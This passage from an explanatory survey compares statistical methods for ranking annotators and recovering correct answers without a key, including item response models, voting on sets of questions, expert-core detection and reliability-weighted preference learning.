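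The drawback of this model is its large number of parameters. With four categories, each annotator's table has 12 free entries, and the whole model has 63 parameters to fit to 315 ratings. As a result, the category assigned to patient 36, who received four ratings of 3 and three of 4, depended on the priors. The fit without priors put the patient in category 4 with a probability of 1.00. When Swartz and colleagues added weak priors, the model instead chose category 3 with a probability of 0.96, and with other priors that probability ranged from 0.60 to 0.98. The anaesthetists all agreed on a 4 for only one patient, so there was very little data on how they rate patients in that category.

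Dawid and Skene's model has no parameter for item difficulty, so it treats an annotator as equally likely to err on a borderline patient and an obvious one in the same category. It also requires every item to have the same categories, so it can't be used for the toxicology test.

Even where the model applies, it doesn't produce a ranking directly. An organiser has to reduce each annotator's table to one number, such as the average chance of a correct response. That number can be misleading, because an annotator who always rates exactly one step too high is never right, but an organiser who knows this can recover nearly all the correct ratings.

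### A Bayesian model for multiple-choice tests

Bachrach, Minka and colleagues (2012), in *How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers*, developed a model that suits the toxicology test better. It gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination τ. The chance that the person knows the answer is

K = Φ(√τ(θ - b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. Anybody who doesn't know guesses evenly among the L options, as in cultural consensus theory, but competence now varies from question to question. With τ = 1, someone whose ability is 0.5 above a question's difficulty knows the answer with a probability of 0.69. With eight options, they get it right 73 per cent of the time. Nobody's chance falls below 1/L, so a vote for an option never counts against it, as it did for Jonas, Kira and Leo.

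The model has priors on the abilities, difficulties and discriminations, and it outputs a mean and variance for each person's ability. Bachrach and colleagues tested it on 120 people who had taken Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test with 60 multiple-choice questions. By combining the group's answers without the key, the model found the correct answer to 46 questions, fewer than the 50 that the best person in the sample got right.

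They then scored everyone against the inferred key and compared the results with the true scores. The correlation of about 0.85 is encouraging, but the two keys agree on 46 questions, so the two sets of scores share most of their marks. The comparison also simply counted matches, so it doesn't test the model's own ability estimates.

In a second test, online workers judged whether documents were relevant to search queries. The model got 210 of 369 judgments right and majority vote got 206, too small a difference to mean much. On the intelligence test, a simpler version of the model that included people's abilities but not the difficulty of the questions did better than one that included only difficulty, which is equivalent to a majority vote.

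Bachrach and colleagues also used the variances to choose questions. For each question a person hasn't yet answered, the program computes how much the variance of their ability would shrink after each possible response, and averages these reductions, weighted by how likely each response is. It then asks the question with the largest expected reduction. This gave more accurate scores than a fixed set of questions at every test length. They tested this method only with the answer key, so the toxicology company would first need reasonably certain answers from an earlier batch of applicants.

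Assuming that people who don't know an answer guess evenly among the options is risky here too, because the model treats a shared misconception as knowledge. *Can this model grade a test without knowing the answers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the capital of Australia, which many people think is Sydney. Answers to enough other questions could correct for this by showing whose answers to trust.

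### A comparison on six datasets

Wullschleger and colleagues fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter logistic models to six datasets without using an answer key. Experts had confirmed the true labels in all six.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Items | Labels per item | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim | Lookalike animals, 15 classes | 20 | 10,484 | 5.0 | 80.8% |
| MusicGenres | Music clips, 10 classes | 44 | 700 | 4.2 | 69.7% |
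| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 164 | 560 | 10.0 | 89.3% |
| SentimentPolarity | Positive or negative film reviews | 203 | 4,999 | 5.6 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR10H | Small photographs, 10 classes | 2,571 | 10,000 | 51.4 | 99.2% |
| CIFAR10N | Small photographs, 10 classes | 747 | 50,000 | 3.0 | 91.2% |

Each model was run in two forms. The uniform form spreads errors evenly over the wrong classes. The other form, CM-IRT, combines the logistic curve with a confusion matrix, so it accounts for both differences in item difficulty and each annotator's tendency to confuse particular classes.

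Wullschleger and colleagues fitted their model using the alternating loop with variational inference, which describes each ability and item property by a simple distribution and adjusts its centre and width. Each of the 10,000 rounds recomputed the answers exactly and then moved the distributions one small step. They had also tried estimating the answers by variational inference, but this required a prior on the answers. The choice of prior strongly affected how reliable the resulting probabilities were, and the prior that worked differed between datasets.

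#### Recovering abilities

To see how much the missing answer key matters, the researchers fitted each model a second time with the true labels and correlated the two sets of estimates. The results were published as plots, without exact values. Ability estimates from the two fits agreed closely in all three models on every dataset except CIFAR10N. Difficulty estimates were less reliable, especially in the two- and three-parameter models on CIFAR10H. Discrimination was harder to recover, and the guessing floor was the hardest.

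The models probably failed on CIFAR10N because it has only three labels per photograph and its annotators are similar in accuracy. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, compared with 24 in MusicGenres. CIFAR10H annotators were just as similar in accuracy, but the models had fifty labels per photograph.

The close agreement on abilities suggests that an answer key would change an organiser's estimates little. But it doesn't validate the model, because both fits rest on the same assumptions. If a test measures two separate skills, for example, both fits will combine them into one number in much the same way, and the correlation will still be high. Validating the model would require an outside measure of competence, such as performance on later work.

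Some of the agreement was also easy to achieve, because the majority vote on CIFAR10H was right for 99 per cent of the photographs. The model fitted without an answer key therefore started with nearly the same information as the model fitted with one. MusicGenres is a better test because the majority was wrong on three clips in ten.

#### Recovering labels

Wullschleger and colleagues also compared the inferred labels with the true ones, scoring each method by F1. This score combines precision, the share of items given a label that belong to that class, with recall, the share of the class's items that the method found. A perfect score is 1. MACE, one of the competing methods, assumes that annotators either give the true label or answer without regard to the item.

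| Dataset | Majority vote | GLAD | Dawid-Skene | MACE | Uniform Rasch | Best logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim | 0.8115 | 0.8236 | 0.8429 | 0.8227 | 0.8246 | 0.8458 |
| MusicGenres | 0.6935 | 0.7875 | 0.7714 | 0.7979 | 0.7956 | 0.7956 |
| RTE | 0.9167 | 0.9264 | 0.9291 | 0.9221 | 0.9193 | 0.9305 |
| SentimentPolarity | 0.8891 | 0.9175 | 0.9151 | 0.9155 | 0.9184 | 0.9184 |
| CIFAR10H | 0.9925 | 0.9924 | 0.9929 | 0.9925 | 0.9928 | 0.9928 |
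| CIFAR10N | 0.9116 | 0.9117 | 0.9079 | 0.9114 | 0.9116 | 0.9151 |

A logistic model had the highest score on four of the six datasets, but the leads over the best competitor were tiny. The lead was about one item on RTE and about four of 4,499 reviews on SentimentPolarity. The last column also shows the best of six logistic variants for each dataset, selected after the results were known, a choice that an organiser without true labels couldn't make.

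The confusion matrices made a clearer difference. On Dopanim, where many species look alike, Dawid-Skene and the CM-IRT models scored well above the other methods. On CIFAR10N, Dawid-Skene, which had to estimate about 67,000 error rates from 135,000 labels, did worse than a majority vote. CM-IRT also has a confusion matrix for each annotator but scored best on that dataset, perhaps because its priors kept it from fitting a handful of labels too closely.

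Unlike F1, the Brier score takes into account how certain a method is. It is the average squared difference between the method's probabilities and the true labels, so lower is better. GLAD had the best Brier score on three datasets, Dawid-Skene on two and a logistic model on one. On SentimentPolarity, GLAD scored 0.0688 and the best logistic model 0.0712. The logistic models define difficulty more conventionally, but this did not generally improve their probabilities.

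#### Random annotators

Wullschleger and colleagues also tested the methods on Dopanim after replacing all the labels from up to half of the twenty annotators with random ones. Every method handled a few random annotators well, and the advantage over majority vote grew as more were added. Dawid-Skene did better than CM-IRT with few random annotators and worse with many. These results are also available only as plots.

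These annotators, whom Wullschleger and colleagues call adversarial, answer at random, which makes them a fairly mild threat. With 15 classes, two such annotators choose the same label on only about one image in 15, so they rarely outvote anyone. The test also measured the recovered labels, so it doesn't show how well the models ranked the remaining annotators.

### Choosing between a fitted model and a spectral method

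HITSnDIFFs and a fitted item response model take the same responses but provide an organiser with different things.

| | HITSnDIFFs | Item response model without a key |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | An order | An ability for each, with a margin of error in Bayesian versions |
| Items | A weight for each option | Difficulty, and sometimes discrimination and guessing |
| Answers | The best-weighted option | A probability for each option |
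| Wrong options | Weighted separately | Usually treated alike |
| Consistent responses | Proven to find the order | No such proof |
| Starting values | Affect only the direction | Can affect the solution |

The proof holds only for ideal data, but how a model treats wrong options can matter on real tests. A model that treats them all alike loses information when they have a clear order, but an unstable order, like the one on the physics test, can't distort its results.

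Item difficulties are most useful when applicants answer different questions. If the question sets overlap, a fitted model can account for one person getting a harder set. The company can also use the difficulties to decide which questions to drop or rewrite, though Wullschleger and colleagues' results suggest trusting the difficulties less than the abilities.

Fitting a graded response model was slow in Chen and colleagues' tests. GLAD is simpler, though, and Whitehill and colleagues fitted it to a million images in about ten minutes on a single processor core. The toxicology company could easily run both spectral and item-response methods and look more closely at applicants whom the two rank differently.

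A model is worth fitting for its margins of error, even if the ranking comes from another method. On sixty questions that applicants get right about three-quarters of the time, the standard error of a Rasch ability is about 0.3, even with an answer key. If the abilities of the hundred applicants follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the 20th and 21st differ by about 0.04, and the chance that the 20th is really the better of the two is 53 per cent. The chance reaches 90 per cent only when the 20th is compared with somebody ranked around 38th. The variational fit probably understates these margins, because it treats the abilities as independent of one another and estimates them with the inferred answers held fixed. The company would do better to give the applicants on either side of the cut-off more questions than to rely on their exact ranks.

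## Crowds in which most answers are wrong or copied

Item response models fitted without an answer key usually start from the majority vote, so they work only if the majority is right fairly often. Like the agreement formula, they also assume that people make mistakes independently. Both conditions could fail among the toxicology applicants. The majority will often be wrong if only six of the hundred know the subject, and applicants who ask the same chatbot will make the same mistakes.

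### Voting on sets of questions

Baba (2018), in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing*, points out that most methods treat people who give majority answers as reliable, which gives those answers more weight even when they are wrong. Li, Baba and Kashima (2017), in *Hyper Questions*, propose voting on sets of questions, called hyper-questions, instead of single questions. Experts often agree on every question in a set, while people who guess rarely do.

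Suppose experts are right 90 per cent of the time and everyone else guesses at random among five options. On a single question, two experts are both right with probability 0.81, and two guessers choose the same option with probability 0.2. The probabilities of doing so on all three questions in a set are 0.9⁶ = 0.53 and 0.2³ = 0.008, so the ratio between them rises from 4 to 66.

The method works as follows:

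1. Form every possible set of k questions.
2. Join each person's answers to the questions in a set into one string, such as DCE.
3. On each set, find the string that the most people gave.
4. Count each winning string as one vote for every answer in it, and take the answer with the most votes on each question.

Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, give an example with three experts and three guessers:

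| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | D | C | D | E | B | C | A | E |
| Expert 1 | D | C | D | E | B | C | A | E |
| Expert 2 | D | C | B | E | B | C | A | C |
| Expert 3 | D | C | D | D | B | C | A | E |
| Guesser 1 | C | B | A | A | E | C | D | B |
| Guesser 2 | A | B | E | A | B | E | E | C |
| Guesser 3 | C | A | B | E | B | B | A | C |

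An ordinary majority vote picks the wrong answer, C, on question 8 and ties between B and D on question 3. With k = 3, 21 sets include question 8. The correct answer, E, wins outright on 12 of them, C wins on 3, and 6 are ties, so E wins the final vote. Question 3 also has 12 sets for the correct answer and 3 for the wrong one. The other six questions stay correct.

Larger crowds need larger sets of questions. With six experts and 94 guessers, about four experts would answer every question in a set of three correctly. But three questions allow only 125 possible answer strings, so four guessers will quite often give the same string. With five questions, there are 3,125 possible strings. Three or four experts would still get all five right, while three guessers would give the same string on only about one set in 70.

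Li, Baba and Kashima suggest sets of five questions. A 60-question test contains about 5.5 million such sets, so they sample them by shuffling the questions, cutting the list into groups of five, and repeating this 100 times.

The method is less suited to preference comparisons. Each comparison has only two options, so a set of five has only 32 possible answer strings, and guessers often match by chance. Longer sets would make these matches rarer, but experts are less likely to get every answer in a longer set right.

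Chen and colleagues object that voting on sets cannot measure or rank annotators' abilities. An organiser could still grade the annotators against the inferred answers, though this has the usual problems of counting right answers.

### Removing the guessers one by one

Kawase and colleagues look for the experts directly, using how surprising each pair's agreement is. Let p be the average agreement rate in the crowd. If two people agree on τ of m questions, the probability of at least that much agreement at the average rate is

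P = Σ C(m, i) pⁱ(1 - p)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = τ to m

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions from m. The pair's weight is -log P, which is large for pairs that agree far more than average. The algorithm adds up each person's weights with everyone else, removes the person with the lowest total, recalculates the totals, and repeats.

If you use the plain number of shared answers as the weight in the example above, the algorithm removes Guesser 1 first, then Guesser 2, Guesser 3 and Expert 2. This leaves Experts 1 and 3, who have the most right answers, eight and seven. The order of removal therefore ranks the annotators, which voting on sets doesn't do. On the real quizzes that Kawase and colleagues tested, the people removed later tended to be more accurate. On two quizzes, the algorithm put the five most accurate people in the right order.

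The Top-2 rule infers each answer by accepting whatever the last two people remaining agree on. If they disagree, it brings people back, starting with the most recently removed, until two people give the same answer.

Kawase and colleagues also define an expert core, the group left at the stage where the lowest total is highest. They prove that this core is unlikely to contain a guesser if there are enough questions. For 100 applicants, five options, experts with 90 per cent accuracy and a probability of 95 per cent, their formula requires about ten billion questions. Their simulations show that the method needs far fewer in practice.

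### Results with few experts

In these simulations, 100 people answered 50 questions with five options each, and everyone except the experts guessed. The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly.

| Experts | Expert accuracy | Majority vote | GLAD | Sets of five | Top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 27.3 | 26.4 | 27.2 | 51.9 |
| 2 | 90% | 29.0 | 35.3 | 70.4 | 87.9 |
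| 6 | 70% | 42.6 | 86.5 | 75.5 | 91.1 |
| 6 | 90% | 55.0 | 98.4 | 99.7 | 98.9 |

With six experts at 90 per cent accuracy, voting on sets recovers nearly the whole answer key, even though about 76 per cent of all individual answers are wrong. GLAD does almost as well with six experts, even though it strengthens the majority, but it fails with two.

These results contradict the claim by Wullschleger and colleagues that a crowd with more than half its labels wrong is uninformative. On two-option questions, such a crowd misleads any method that relies on the majority. But with five options, random guesses are wrong 80 per cent of the time, so a crowd can be mostly wrong and still better than chance. In Wullschleger and colleagues' own test on Dopanim, the models still beat majority vote when half the annotators were random, which made roughly 64 per cent of the labels wrong.

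Li, Baba and Kashima collected the six quizzes on which Chen and colleagues later tested HITSnDIFFs. They used Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing platform, and asked everyone to answer every question. Kawase and colleagues reran the methods on these quizzes, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Quiz | Best person | Majority vote | GLAD | Sets of five | Top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 79 | 63 | 54 | 70 | 75 |
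| English | 70 | 47 | 57 | 54 | 73 |
| IT | 84 | 76 | 72 | 83 | 80 |
| Medicine | 92 | 67 | 69 | 85 | 94 |
| Pokémon | 100 | 65 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Science | 85 | 55 | 55 | 61 | 90 |

Voting on sets beat the majority vote on all six quizzes, by an average of 13 percentage points. Top-2 did better still and beat the best individual on three quizzes. But Top-2's designers ran the comparison, and a single question is worth 3 to 5 points on quizzes this short. The consistent lead over majority vote is more convincing than the differences between the two expert-finding methods.

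In *Quality Control for Crowdsourced Bilingual Dictionary in Low-Resource Languages*, Chida, Murakami and Pituxcoosuvarn (2022) simulated twenty workers building a dictionary of 1,000 words. Some workers translated words and others judged each translation right or wrong. Voting on sets made the dictionary more accurate, but assigning tasks to workers with a good record helped more, and doing both worked best. Votes on sets often failed to produce a winner, so workers had to translate the word again. The combined method needed the least work once the workers' average ability, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 0.5. At that average, four of the twenty workers had an ability above 0.7, while only two did at an average of 0.4.

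### Shared misconceptions

Voting on sets and Kawase and colleagues' method both assume that people who don't know an answer guess at random. Kawase and colleagues concede that real non-experts may not. Suppose 60 per cent of the 94 non-experts choose the same wrong answer on each of three questions. About 20 of them will then give the same wrong string for the set, while only about four experts give the correct one, so the wrong string wins the vote.

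One misleading question in a set of five does much less harm. The people who share the misconception are guessing on the other four questions, so few of them give the same five answers. Voting on sets can therefore correct an isolated misconception, but it fails when most of the questions mislead people.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but crowds tend to get this wrong. Surprisingly popular voting asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

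For example, suppose 60 per cent of a crowd say yes and predict that 80 per cent will agree with them. The other 40 per cent say no, but they know the mistake is common and predict that 70 per cent will say yes. On average, the crowd predicts that 24 per cent will say no. The actual share is 40 per cent, so the method selects "no". This works because people who know the right answer often know the popular wrong one too.

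Researchers at Peking University apply a similar idea to open questions. They rank the answers so that, as far as possible, people expect others to give only answers ranked below their own. On a puzzle about circles, the correct answer ranked first although only 16 respondents gave it.

Asking people how confident they are is another way to find experts in a weak crowd. Some people are overconfident, so the method Baba describes estimates how often each person reports high confidence when right and when wrong. The toxicology company could ask for predictions or confidence ratings, but either would make the test longer.

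### When two people share errors

Dependent errors can spoil a ranking even if everyone beats chance. Take the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Carla, who are 90, 80 and 60 per cent accurate. If they err independently, Ben and Carla agree on 56 per cent of two-option items. Suppose they learned some of the same mistakes from one textbook, which raises this to 65 per cent, and that nothing else changes. Their excess agreement rises from 0.12 to 0.30, and the formula gives

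v₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.30 = 0.256

With v₁ = 0.51, v₂ = 0.95 and v₃ = 0.32, the estimated accuracies are 75 per cent for Ana, 97 per cent for Ben and 66 per cent for Carla, so Ana drops from first place to second, behind Ben.

Fewer than three extra shared mistakes on a 60-item test are enough for this. Ben and Carla's accuracies are unchanged, but they are now both wrong on 12.5 per cent of the items instead of 8 per cent. Ana loses first place even earlier, once Ben and Carla agree on more than 58 per cent of the items, because the formula ranks her above Ben only if Carla agrees with her more often than with him. If Ben and Carla agreed on more than 67 per cent, Ben's estimated accuracy would exceed 100 per cent, which would at least alert the organiser.

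A few people who share answers affect the ranking less in a large crowd than in a small one. Suppose 100 people answer two-option questions. Most work independently and are right 70 per cent of the time, but some submit the same set of answers, which is 60 per cent right. With five copiers, the leading eigenvector of the agreement matrix gives each copier 0.67 times the score of an independent person, although the correct ratio is 0.5. With ten copiers, the ratio is 1.17, so the copiers rank first even though they are the least accurate.

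Methods designed to find a few experts are especially vulnerable, because they look for a small group that agrees unusually often. If two applicants submit identical answers, they will probably be the last two left in Kawase and colleagues' procedure, and the Top-2 rule will accept all their answers. In a vote on sets of five, ten copiers outnumber the three or four experts who get a whole set right. HITSnDIFFs is similarly vulnerable if the ten copiers end up together at one end of a ranking of a hundred people, because their identical answers have zero entropy and the entropy rule therefore treats that end as the top.

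### Annotators who use language models

Applicants who have never met can give the same answers if they use the same language model. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants copy their answers from a model that is right 75 per cent of the time on two-option questions. Another 69 answer independently and are right 70 per cent of the time, and one is a specialist who is right 95 per cent of the time. In the leading eigenvector, the specialist scores 2.2 times as high as one of the 69 independent applicants, but each applicant who copied scores 3.6 times as high, so all twenty places would go to applicants who copied.

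In practice, a model's answers vary with the wording of the prompt and from one run to the next, so its users would agree less than in the example and the effect would be smaller. It would still favour them over equally accurate people who worked alone.

The problem would remain even if the model were more accurate. Applicants who used a model that was right 95 per cent of the time would deserve high marks for their answers, but those marks wouldn't be evidence of what the applicants know. The company wants people who can spot a model's mistakes. If it hired these applicants and they kept using the model, it would be paying them for judgments it could have got directly from the model.

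Developers also use language models as annotators, for example to judge which of two outputs is better. Models can make the same errors, particularly when they come from the same family. Five versions of one model may therefore agree with each other more than with a better model from another developer, and a ranking based on agreement could put all five above the better model.

### Finding groups that share answers

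People who share answers agree with each other much more than their agreement with everyone else would suggest. In the example with ten copiers, the copiers agree with each other on every item but with an independent person on only 54 per cent of items. If they agreed with each other because they were always right, each would agree with that person on 70 per cent.

The eigenvalues of the agreement matrix can also reveal a group. If all 100 people worked independently, the second eigenvalue would stay below 1 on a very long test, but chance could raise it to 4 or 5 on a test of sixty questions. The ten copiers raise it to about 9, more than half the leading eigenvalue of 16.

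A cartel is a small group that tries to steer the crowd away from the truth. According to Chhan and colleagues, Parisi and colleagues proved that the spectral meta-learner is robust to a cartel and that the entries of its leading eigenvector can help to identify one. This depends on the cartel being small, as the different results with five and ten copiers suggest.

Other methods model the dependence between people's errors, including one that Li, Rubinstein and Cohn published in 2019, which Wullschleger and colleagues mention. One way to do this is to divide the items with the same correct answer into hidden subtypes, such as questions that a popular chatbot gets right and questions it gets wrong. The model then assumes that people err independently only within a subtype, so thirty people making the chatbot's mistake no longer count as thirty separate pieces of evidence. Such a model has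 more parameters to estimate, which is a drawback on a short test.

The company can prevent some kinds of false agreement by changing the test. Kawase and colleagues suggest showing each person the options in a random order, so that people who always choose the first option don't agree with one another. This also makes a shared list of letters useless, though applicants can still share the answers themselves.

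Checking for groups becomes much harder when nearly everyone else is guessing. An expert agrees with a guesser no more often than two guessers agree, so experts, like people who copy, agree more often than chance only with each other. If six friends shared a set of wrong answers and each changed a few at random, their responses would follow the same pattern as those of six experts who each make a few mistakes. No analysis of the response matrix could tell the two groups apart, so the company would need outside evidence, such as a few questions whose answers it already knows.

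## Estimating reliability from preference comparisons

A preference comparison is an item with two options, so the earlier methods can rank annotators from comparisons much as they do from yes-no questions. The correct option is the better output, assuming that one of the two is better. Unlike quiz questions, comparisons are also linked through the rewards of their outputs, which are the scores that a reward model is trained to estimate. A large difference in reward should make a comparison easy. Once a model can score any output, we can use its scores to check one annotator's choices against what other annotators preferred on different pairs.

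### Weighted votes in Crowd-PrefRL

Chhan and colleagues don't use this link to estimate reliability. They treat each comparison as a separate yes-no question. Their system, Crowd-PrefRL, trains simulated robots to walk or run from the judgments of a crowd. It repeats five steps:

1. Select pairs of short clips of the robot's movement, favouring pairs on which several reward models disagree.
2. Ask every member of the crowd which clip in each pair is better.
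3. Compute a weight for each member with the spectral meta-learner, which ranks people from the covariance of their answers, and take a weighted vote on each pair.
4. Train the reward models on the winning labels.
5. Train the robot to earn more reward, which produces new clips.

The members were all simulated, and they judged the clips' true rewards imperfectly. They differed in how consistent they were, how much extra weight they gave to the end of a clip, and how often they made accidental errors. Chhan and colleagues set the ranges so that most members would err on 15 to 40 per cent of pairs, because an earlier study had found error rates of 12 to 37 per cent among real people.

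On a walking task, they drew 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 members. The weighted vote made fewer errors than a majority vote in about 90 per cent of the crowds, and in nearly all of them it also beat the best single member. The gain over majority vote was mostly below 4 percentage points. It grew with the spread of error rates in the crowd, which makes sense because equal weights are already right when members are equally reliable.

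To see whether such a small gain matters, Chhan and colleagues trained robots on three tasks with two crowds of 15. In one crowd, the weighted vote was about 4 points more accurate than the majority vote. Robots that learned from the weighted vote did better on all three tasks, and on two of them they came close to robots that learned from the true reward. In the other crowd, the two votes were about equally accurate, and the robots trained on them differed much less. Chhan and colleagues think small gains add up because the reward from one round affects which clips the crowd sees in the next. But they picked the first crowd for its large gain, so a typical crowd would benefit less.

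Crowd-PrefRL weights crowd members but doesn't select among them. It also requires every member to judge every pair, so a crowd of fifteen makes fifteen judgments for each training label. That much repetition is normal in a screening test but expensive for training data.

### A minority with a different goal

Chhan and colleagues also examined the weights of people whose preferences differ from the majority's. A simulated one-legged robot could run forward or jump high. Of 15 simulated people, 11 preferred the clip with faster running and 4 preferred the one with higher jumps. After 25,000 training steps, the robot couldn't yet do both well, and clips with more of one tended to have slightly less of the other. The weights split roughly at zero, with the majority's above and the minority's below.

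A negative weight reverses an annotator's vote, so a preference for jumping would count as evidence for running. The weight alone doesn't show whether the annotator misread the question or has a different goal.

The clips also affect whether the groups separate. After 100,000 steps the robot could run and jump well at the same time, so the two groups preferred the same clips and their weights no longer differed. If running and jumping had been unrelated, the minority's weights would have been near zero, like those of people who choose at random, even though the minority would still have agreed with one another.

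In a larger simulated crowd, split 110 to 40, Chhan and colleagues fitted bell curves to the weights to count the groups. They found two groups with the early clips and one with the later clips. For the early clips, a separate weighted vote within each group recovered the majority's preferences without error and the minority's with an error of about 1 per cent.

### The reliability parameter

The spectral meta-learner estimates one overall accuracy per person, whether the pairs are easy or hard. A model that includes the reward can make accuracy depend on the pair. In the usual version, an annotator prefers the better output with probability

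P = 1/(1 + exp(-βd))

where d is the difference in reward and β is the annotator's reliability parameter. With β = 1 for everyone, this is the standard formula for fitting a reward model.

| Annotator | d = 0.25 | d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| β = -1 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The annotator with β = 0.2 is close to guessing. The one with β = -1 tends to choose the worse output, and does so more reliably as the difference in quality grows.

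The formula is the same as GLAD's, with β in place of ability and d in place of the item's easiness. Like GLAD, it fits poorly when only specialists can see the difference, such as a dosage error. Liu and colleagues add that a single β can't describe a person who is reliable on some kinds of prompts and unreliable on others. They mention extensions in which β varies with the type of prompt or the person's background.

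Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, describe an alternative in which each annotator has a fixed probability q of reporting the choice that the standard formula generates, and otherwise reports the opposite:

P = q/(1 + exp(-d)) + (1 - q)/(1 + exp(d))

With q = 0.9, P is 0.69 at d = 1 and never rises above 0.9, however large d is. This model suits a knowledgeable person who sometimes clicks the wrong button, while the β model suits a careful person who can't see small differences.

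Pairs are poor for estimating β if they are so close that everyone guesses or so far apart that nearly everyone is right. If the rewards were known, the most informative pairs would be those on which the annotator is right about 92 per cent of the time. Sixty such comparisons would still leave a standard error of about 20 per cent of β.

### Learning the rewards and the reliabilities together

In practice you know neither the rewards nor the βs. Joint estimation starts from a guess at both and adjusts them to make the annotators' actual choices more probable. For a comparison of outputs 1 and 2, let d be the current reward of output 1 minus that of output 2, and let P be the predicted chance that the annotator prefers output 1. Let y be 1 if they did prefer it and 0 if they didn't. The adjustments are then proportional to

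change in β: (y - P)d

change in d: (y - P)β

Suppose an annotator with β = 1 compares two pairs, one with d = 2 and one with d = 0.5. If she chooses the lower-scoring output only on the close pair, the two adjustments to β add up to -0.07. If she does so only on the wide pair, they add up to -1.57. As in GLAD, an error on an easy comparison lowers β far more than an error on a hard one.

The adjustment to d gives reliable annotators more influence over the reward. Suppose output 1 leads by 1 and an annotator prefers output 2. The adjustment to the lead is -1.76 if the annotator's β is 2, -0.11 if it is 0.2, and +0.27 if it is -1. The lead grows in the last case because an annotator with a negative β is more likely to choose the worse output.

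When a neural network produces the rewards, adjusting d means adjusting the network, which also changes the scores of similar outputs. Annotators can therefore contribute to each other's estimates without comparing any of the same pairs.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the β model with the EM algorithm instead of small adjustments. The logistic curve makes exact updates awkward, so Shejole and colleagues add a hidden variable to each comparison, with a Pólya-Gamma distribution, that turns the curve into a simpler Gaussian form. If the rewards stay fixed, an update of this kind gives

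new β = Σ(y - ½)d / Σwd², where w = tanh(βd/2)/(2βd)

and w uses the old β. For example, someone might prefer the better output on eight of ten pairs, all with d = 1. Starting from β = 1, the updates give 1.30, 1.36 and 1.38. They approach 1.39, the value at which the model predicts eight correct choices in ten.

Shejole and colleagues report that their method outperformed several baselines and was robust to spammers and adversarial workers. It weights workers rather than selecting them. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the method scores a fixed collection of items, so unlike a reward model, it can't score a new answer.

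### Why the scales trade off

The choice probabilities depend only on the product of an annotator's β and the reward difference d, so doubling every reward and halving every β leaves them unchanged. Multiplying all the rewards and βs by -1 also leaves them unchanged, which is the mirror-image problem of the earlier methods. Adding the same number to every reward is harmless, because only differences matter.

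Hosseini and colleagues prove that these are the only ambiguities if the comparisons link all the outputs and if shared comparisons of outputs with different rewards link all the annotators whose β isn't zero.

Suppose the toxicology company gave half its applicants one set of answers to compare and the other half an entirely different set. Doubling the rewards in one set and halving the βs of the people who compared them would leave the model's fit unchanged, so the company could rank people within each half but not across the two. A shared neural network may link the halves by giving similar answers similar scores, but the proof doesn't cover that.

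Hosseini and colleagues fix the scale by dividing all the reliabilities by the one with the largest absolute value, so that one becomes 1 or -1. This scaling doesn't affect the ranking. Fixing the sign requires outside evidence or an assumption about the crowd.

### Trusting, ignoring or flipping annotators

Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable annotators outnumber those who report inverted preferences. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, starts with the same reward for every output and the same small positive reliability for every annotator. The first update to the rewards is therefore close to an ordinary fit that weights all annotators equally, and it moves the rewards in the direction that more annotators support. After that, estimated reliability rises for annotators who agree with the emerging rewards, drifts towards zero for those who choose at random, and becomes negative for those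 who consistently disagree.

The first test used four simulated annotators, who each compared their own set of 256 pairs. The table gives the percentage of 200 runs that found the right direction under each of two ways of setting the initial rewards.

| Simulated annotators | Large random differences | No differences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 18 | 100 |
| 3 reliable, 1 inverting | 36 | 100 |
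| 1 reliable, 3 inverting | 62.5 | 0 |

Large random starting differences point in an arbitrary direction before the method has used any comparison, and later adjustments tend to reinforce that direction. With the smaller differences that neural networks usually start from, runs with a reliable majority still found the right direction at least 92 per cent of the time.

In another simulation, Hosseini and colleagues tried every possible mix of reliable, guessing and inverting annotators in groups of ten. Starting from equal rewards, the method found the right direction about 99 per cent of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered inverters. When inverters outnumbered reliable annotators, it learned the reversed rewards. Guessers favour neither side, so the reliable annotators don't need to be a majority. However, having many guessers made the outcome less certain when the other two groups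 were close in size.

TriTrust-PBRL also worked when simulated robots learned from the rewards. With three reliable annotators and one inverter, no two of whom judged the same pair, a trained robot arm swept an object into a hole about 85 per cent of the time. A robot that learned from the true reward succeeded every time. Weighting all annotators equally led to almost no successes, and RIME, a method for detecting unreliable individual comparisons, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate.

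An inverter can be more useful than a guesser. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, a robot trained on comparisons from two reliable annotators and three guessers scored 263. Replacing one guesser with an inverter raised the score to 533. At small budgets, the replacement helped in three of the four cases that Hosseini and colleagues could compare, but the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Annotators who invert only some of the time are less useful, and the method mostly ignored them in the tests.

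All these annotators were simulated from the β model, so the tests don't show how often real people have a stable negative β. TriTrust-PBRL weights annotators and reverses the answers of some, but removes nobody. A company that finds an applicant with a clearly negative β would do better to ask whether the applicant misunderstood the instructions than to hire them and reverse their answers.

### Real annotators in language model training

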